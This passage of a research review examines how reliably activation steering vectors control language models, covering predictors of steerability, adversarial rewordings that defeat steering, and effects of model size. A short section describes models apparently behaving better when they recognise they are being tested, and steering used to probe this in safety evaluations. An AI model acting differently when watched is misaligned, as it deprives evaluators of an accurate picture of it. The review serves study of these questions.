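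Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, ran a similar test on 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat. Steering reduced the logit gap on about a third of all prompts, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour. The average gap can still rise if the gains outweigh the losses. For example, if the gap grows by 2 on two-thirds of prompts and shrinks by 1 on the rest, it grows by 1 on average.

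These figures probably overstate how often a user would notice a failure. If the logit gap falls from 5 to 4.5, the prompt counts as anti-steerable, but the model still gives the same answer almost every time.

Building the vector from different prompts did not help. Braun and colleagues tried seven formats, which combined instructions, worked examples and an answer letter at the end. With each format, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on between 29% and 43% of prompts. Vectors for the same behaviour could point in very different directions, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86, yet they performed about equally well.

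### Predicting which behaviours will steer

Some behaviours are easier to steer than others, and the ranking is similar in different models. Tan and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.77 between behaviours' steerability in Llama and in Qwen. To explain why behaviours differ, Braun and colleagues studied the examples used to build each vector and found two properties that predict successful steering.

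One is how well the example pairs agree on a direction. If $d_i = h_i^+ - h_i^-$ is the difference between the two activations in pair $i$, the agreement is the average cosine similarity between these differences and the steering vector:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{v \cdot d_i}{\|v\|\,\|d_i\|}$$

Suppose two pairs give differences of (3, 1) and (3, −1). The steering vector is (3, 0) and the agreement is 0.95. Differences of (3, 6) and (3, −6) would give the same steering vector but an agreement of only 0.45, so an operator can't determine the agreement from the vector alone.

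The other property is how far apart the two groups of activations are along the steering direction. Braun and colleagues measure the position of every activation on the line through the two group means, and compute

$$d' = \frac{|m_+ - m_-|}{\sqrt{(s_+^2 + s_-^2)/2}}$$

where $m$ is a group's mean position and $s$ its standard deviation. With means at 1 and −1, a standard deviation of 0.5 in both groups gives $d' = 4$, so the groups hardly overlap. A standard deviation of 2 gives $d' = 1$, and they overlap heavily.

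Behaviours with high agreement or good separation had larger steering effects and fewer anti-steerable prompts. In a later thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun concludes that steering fails when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. All of this work used one model.

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested such predictors on six Qwen, Gemma and Llama models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and 38 datasets on personas, truthfulness and safety. The best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio, which an operator can compute from the activations already saved for the steering vector:

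1. Subtract one group's mean from the other's to get $v$, and square its length.
2. In each group, take the squared distance of every activation from the group's own mean, and average these.
3. Divide the squared length of $v$ by the sum of the two averages.

In the earlier difference-of-means example, the activations were (3, 1) and (5, 1) with the behaviour, and (1, 1) and (1, 3) without it. The steering vector was (3, −1), so its squared length is 10. Every activation is at distance 1 from its group's mean, so the average squared distance is 1 in both groups and the ratio is 10/(1 + 1) = 5. If the activations were twice as far from their means, the ratio would fall to 10/(4 + 4) = 1.25.

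The table shows how strongly each predictor correlated with steerability. Manifold capacity measures how easily a flat boundary separates the two groups when only a few random dimensions are kept. Intrinsic dimension estimates how many dimensions are needed to describe the differences between examples.

| Predictor | Range over six models | All models, controlling for dataset | All models, controlling for layer |
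|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.69 to 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Agreement | 0.63 to 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Manifold capacity | 0.47 to 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.16 to 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.07 |

Across all models, the signal-to-noise ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with steerability and accounted for 58% of its variation. Each data point was one dataset at one layer. The correlation barely changed when Bhattarai and Alhanai controlled for the layer, so differences between layers explain little of it.

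They also created artificial activations from a known direction plus noise. In these activations, the ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the difference of means matched the true direction. A low ratio may therefore mean that the examples don't isolate the behaviour, in which case better examples could help.

This check takes little effort and is worth doing. It can rank behaviours by how steerable they are likely to be, but it doesn't give a score above which steering can be expected to work. Bhattarai and Alhanai did not test whether well-separated behaviours can be steered without loss of fluency. They also measured steerability only on multiple-choice questions, and Raj's open-ended tests showed that such measurements can be a poor guide to what a steered model writes.

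*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports even higher correlations, of 0.86 to 0.91, between another predictor and the steering effect for concepts that a single token can express. Concepts that score near zero on both can inflate the correlation, but without them it was still 0.83 to 0.93 on the larger models tested, Qwen 7B and Llama 8B.

How well steering works also depends on the behaviour. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) tests 36 vectors on two writing tasks. Steering was most reliable for traits that affect a text's overall structure or style, and least reliable for styles that are unconventional or appear only in places. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) compares broad targets with increasingly specific ones and finds a similar pattern. Increasing the steering strength had its clearest effect on broad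 targets, while specific ones improved less and responded less consistently. Prompting was also less effective on specific targets, where adding more examples helped little and sometimes made results worse.

### When the prompts change

Operators usually build a steering vector from one set of prompts and use it on others. Tan and colleagues tested how well this works by adding instructions, in the system prompt or the user's message, that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Behaviours that were easy to steer with the original prompts were mostly easy to steer with the changed ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen. On average, steering had a smaller effect with the changed prompts, especially in Qwen.

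Vectors also transferred somewhat less well when the added instructions changed the unsteered model's behaviour a lot. The correlation was weak (−0.26 in Llama and −0.46 in Qwen), but it is inconvenient because people often use steering to get behaviour that a model would not normally show.

*FaithSteer-BENCH* asks whether a method still works if the operator sets its strength once and never adjusts it. It chooses the strength that has the largest effect on a separate set of questions, then applies three pass-or-fail tests:

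- Control: the target answer must be likely enough, clearly more likely than without steering, and consistently so.
- Utility: accuracy on four general benchmarks, including MMLU, must not fall too far.
- Robustness: the probability of the target answer must hold up when the prompt changes. The changes include adding a role for the model to play, rewording the template, and encoding the question in Base64, a scheme that turns text into strings of letters and digits.

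The table shows the average probability of the target answer when Contrastive Activation Addition steers refusal.

| Model | Unsteered | Steered | Role added | Template reworded | Base64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.51 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.48 |

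Changing the role or template had mixed effects here and often raised the probability. These changes weakened steering more when the same method targeted hallucination in Llama 2 7B Chat, where adding a role cut the probability from 0.78 to 0.67.

*FaithSteer-BENCH* reports pass or fail results for refusal on all three tests for two methods, Contrastive Activation Addition and Inference-Time Intervention, on these four models. All eight combinations of method and model failed the test of control. On every model, Contrastive Activation Addition passed the utility test and Inference-Time Intervention failed it, perhaps partly because the steering strength was chosen only for its effect on behaviour.

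The robustness verdicts are less convincing. When the question was encoded in Base64, every model gave the target answer a probability of about 0.5, as guessing between two options would. These small models probably could not read the question, so the result is weak evidence about steering. The score also divides the steered probability after the input is changed by the steered probability before, which favours methods with a weak effect. Contrastive Activation Addition passed on Gemma because the target answer's probability fell only from 0.58 to 0.48, a retention of 83%. On Llama 2 7B Chat it fell from 0.77 to 0.51, a retention of 66%, although it ended higher than on Gemma.

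In *Adversarial Robustness of Activation Steering in Large Language Models*, Le and Le (2026) tested four steering methods on reworded questions, using six personas and five models with 1.5 to 30 billion parameters. Three programs searched for small edits to the questions, such as synonyms or altered characters, that kept the meaning but made the model fail. The search stopped when the steered model gave the target answer a probability below 0.3.

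The attacks usually succeeded. On Qwen3 14B with difference-of-means steering, they worked on 85% to 92% of questions for the four personas in the main results, and the average probability of the target answer fell from around 0.84 to 0.22. But steering had raised that probability by only 0.04 to 0.07, so if the edits had only cancelled the steering, it would have returned to about 0.8. Most of the fall probably came from changes in the model's unsteered answers, which Le and Le report only for the original questions.

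A better measure is the share of questions on which steering still pushed the model in the intended direction. The table shows this share for difference of means, before and after the edits.

| Model | Following a religion | Conscientiousness | Self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81% → 54% | 97% → 52% | 88% → 45% |
| Qwen3 14B | 53% → 48% | 90% → 41% | 81% → 33% |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 63% → 46% | 49% → 50% | 62% → 50% |

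When programs searched for the most damaging edits to the questions, vectors that had worked on most questions became about as likely to push the model the wrong way as the right way. This is a serious weakness if users are trying to defeat the steering and can query the model many times. Ordinary typing mistakes may not have the same effect, because they are not chosen to do damage.

Steering can fail when the answer format changes. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* keeps a task the same but swaps the answer labels. Unsteered models followed the new labels, but the steering vector's effect did not reverse to match. The vector seems to have pushed the model towards particular answers instead of making it do the task. Steering can also weaken when the language changes. In SteerScope, vectors built from English examples lost part of their effect in four other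 languages.

### Other model families

The broadest comparison of models is by Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, who tested up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. They did not test vectors for behaviours such as flattery or refusal. They studied three related methods:

- A function vector carries a task, such as giving a country's capital. It is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads on prompts that contain examples of the task, and the operator adds it to the residual stream.
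- A task vector is the activation from a prompt with examples of the task. It replaces the activation at one layer when the model reads a new prompt without examples.
- DoLa uses no vector. It compares the next-token probabilities at the last layer with those at an earlier layer, and favours tokens whose probability has grown.

Da Silva and colleagues tested function and task vectors on 11 tasks, including antonyms, past tenses and translation. They compared each model's accuracy with a vector to its accuracy with five examples in the prompt. The table shows how many combinations of model and task reached a given fraction of the five-example accuracy.

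| Method | Half | Three-quarters | 90% | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, best settings found | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vector | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

Even these figures are optimistic, because they use the best layer for every combination. A thorough search more than doubled the share of function vectors that reached 90%, so settings from one model are often wrong for another. Some models did not respond well at any layer. Task vectors worked more consistently in larger models and worked reasonably well in all seven models with at least 13 billion parameters.

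DoLa's developers had tested it only on the first Llama models. On TruthfulQA, it raised the accuracy of Llama 7B from 26% to 32%. However, it had no effect on Llama 3 8B or 70B, and it lowered the accuracy of Qwen 2 72B from 44% to 39%. Da Silva and colleagues looked for an explanation in the models' architecture but found no clear pattern.

These results are a good reason to test any steering method on the model it will be used on. They are weaker evidence about behaviour vectors, which depend on different mechanisms. Tan and colleagues found similar rankings in Llama and Qwen, which suggests that behaviour vectors are more consistent across models, though this evidence comes from only two.

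### Do larger models resist steering?

A 2026 post, *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, argues that steering could fail as models improve. It tests Gemma 3 models of different sizes by asking them what type of bird a caracara is (a falcon). The steering vector was the activation at the word "owl" minus the activation at "hawk" in an otherwise identical sentence. The goal was to find steering strengths at which the model answered "owl" but could still solve five simple Python problems.

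This range of strengths was narrower in larger models, and the largest ones became incoherent before they gave the wrong answer. The same trend appeared in the three smallest models on two other questions, about geography and planets.

The experiment was small and used one pair of words per vector, while other researchers use hundreds of examples. The author also suspects that making a model state a specific falsehood is unusually hard, because larger models may recall facts through many redundant routes. The result may therefore not apply to steering tone or refusal.

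Other evidence goes against a general decline in steering's effect as models get larger. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) finds a clearly positive effect in all five of its large models (24 to 72 billion parameters) and no detectable trend with size among Qwen3 models up to 14 billion. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, the average effect grew about 3.4-fold from the Pythia model with 160 million parameters to the one with 6.9 billion. Lu and colleagues' cap on the Assistant Axis also worked in models with 32 and 70 billion parameters. These results don't rule out a decline in much larger models.

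Some models can also recover from steering while they write. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) reports that when SAE features pushed Llama 3.3 70B off topic, it recovered in 3.8% of cases, compared with less than 1% for four models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. The researchers had adjusted each feature's strength so that first attempts scored about 30 out of 100. The 70B model never restarted without steering.

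Instructing the 70B model to notice and correct off-topic text raised its rate to 14.8%. The same instruction increased restarts more in larger models than in smaller ones. Resistance also occurred with steering vectors computed from Wikipedia text, at a rate of 3.6%, so it was not specific to SAE features.

A steered model seems to restart its answer mainly in response to the off-topic text it has already written. When McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered model the beginning of an off-topic answer, it corrected itself in 7% to 13.5% of cases, more often than the steered model did. A vector that changes tone or caution produces less text that is clearly off-topic, so it may cause fewer restarts.

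McKenzie and colleagues say they cannot separate the effect of size from the effects of architecture and training. The position of the steered layer may also be a cause. It was 41% of the way through the 70B model but about 60% of the way through three of the smaller ones, so the 70B model had more layers left in which to recover.

There is even less evidence from frontier models. Steering can be used in safety evaluations, where a model may behave better if it recognises that it is being tested. An evaluator could steer the model away from treating the situation as a test and see whether its behaviour gets worse. According to *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, the evaluation company Apollo could not rule out that recognising tests partly explained the low deception rates of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

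The post describes steering as reputedly good for this purpose and suggests that removing SAE features seems to work on recent Claude models, but it gives no measurements for either claim. A failure would also be hard to spot, because a model that behaves well under steering might be safe or might still detect that it is being tested. Anthropic's published 2024 measurements of feature steering used Claude 3 Sonnet, which is now several generations old.

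### Conditions that favour reliable use

An operator can improve the odds in several ways:

- Choose a broad behaviour with well-separated examples. The signal-to-noise ratio costs almost nothing to compute, and it predicted steerability in all six models that Bhattarai and Alhanai tested.
- Use enough examples. In Braun's thesis, vectors from 150 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with vectors from 500 pairs for most behaviours. Vectors for behaviours that were easy to steer settled down with fewer.
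- Build the vector from prompts like the ones users will send. Le and Le partly restored the effect on edited questions by computing difference-of-means vectors from edited examples, mainly in the larger models.
- Search for the layer on the model itself, using real prompts. An automatic method that scores layers by separation and agreement came within two layers of the best one for difference of means on Qwen3 14B. When Le and Le gave it edited examples, it missed by 9 to 17 layers.
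- Check individual prompts as well as the average, and swap the answer labels in multiple-choice tests. Tan and colleagues found label effects even though their examples were balanced.
- Keep the steering away from users who have a reason to defeat it, unless it has survived a deliberate attack. Le and Le found no extraction method that was consistently robust.
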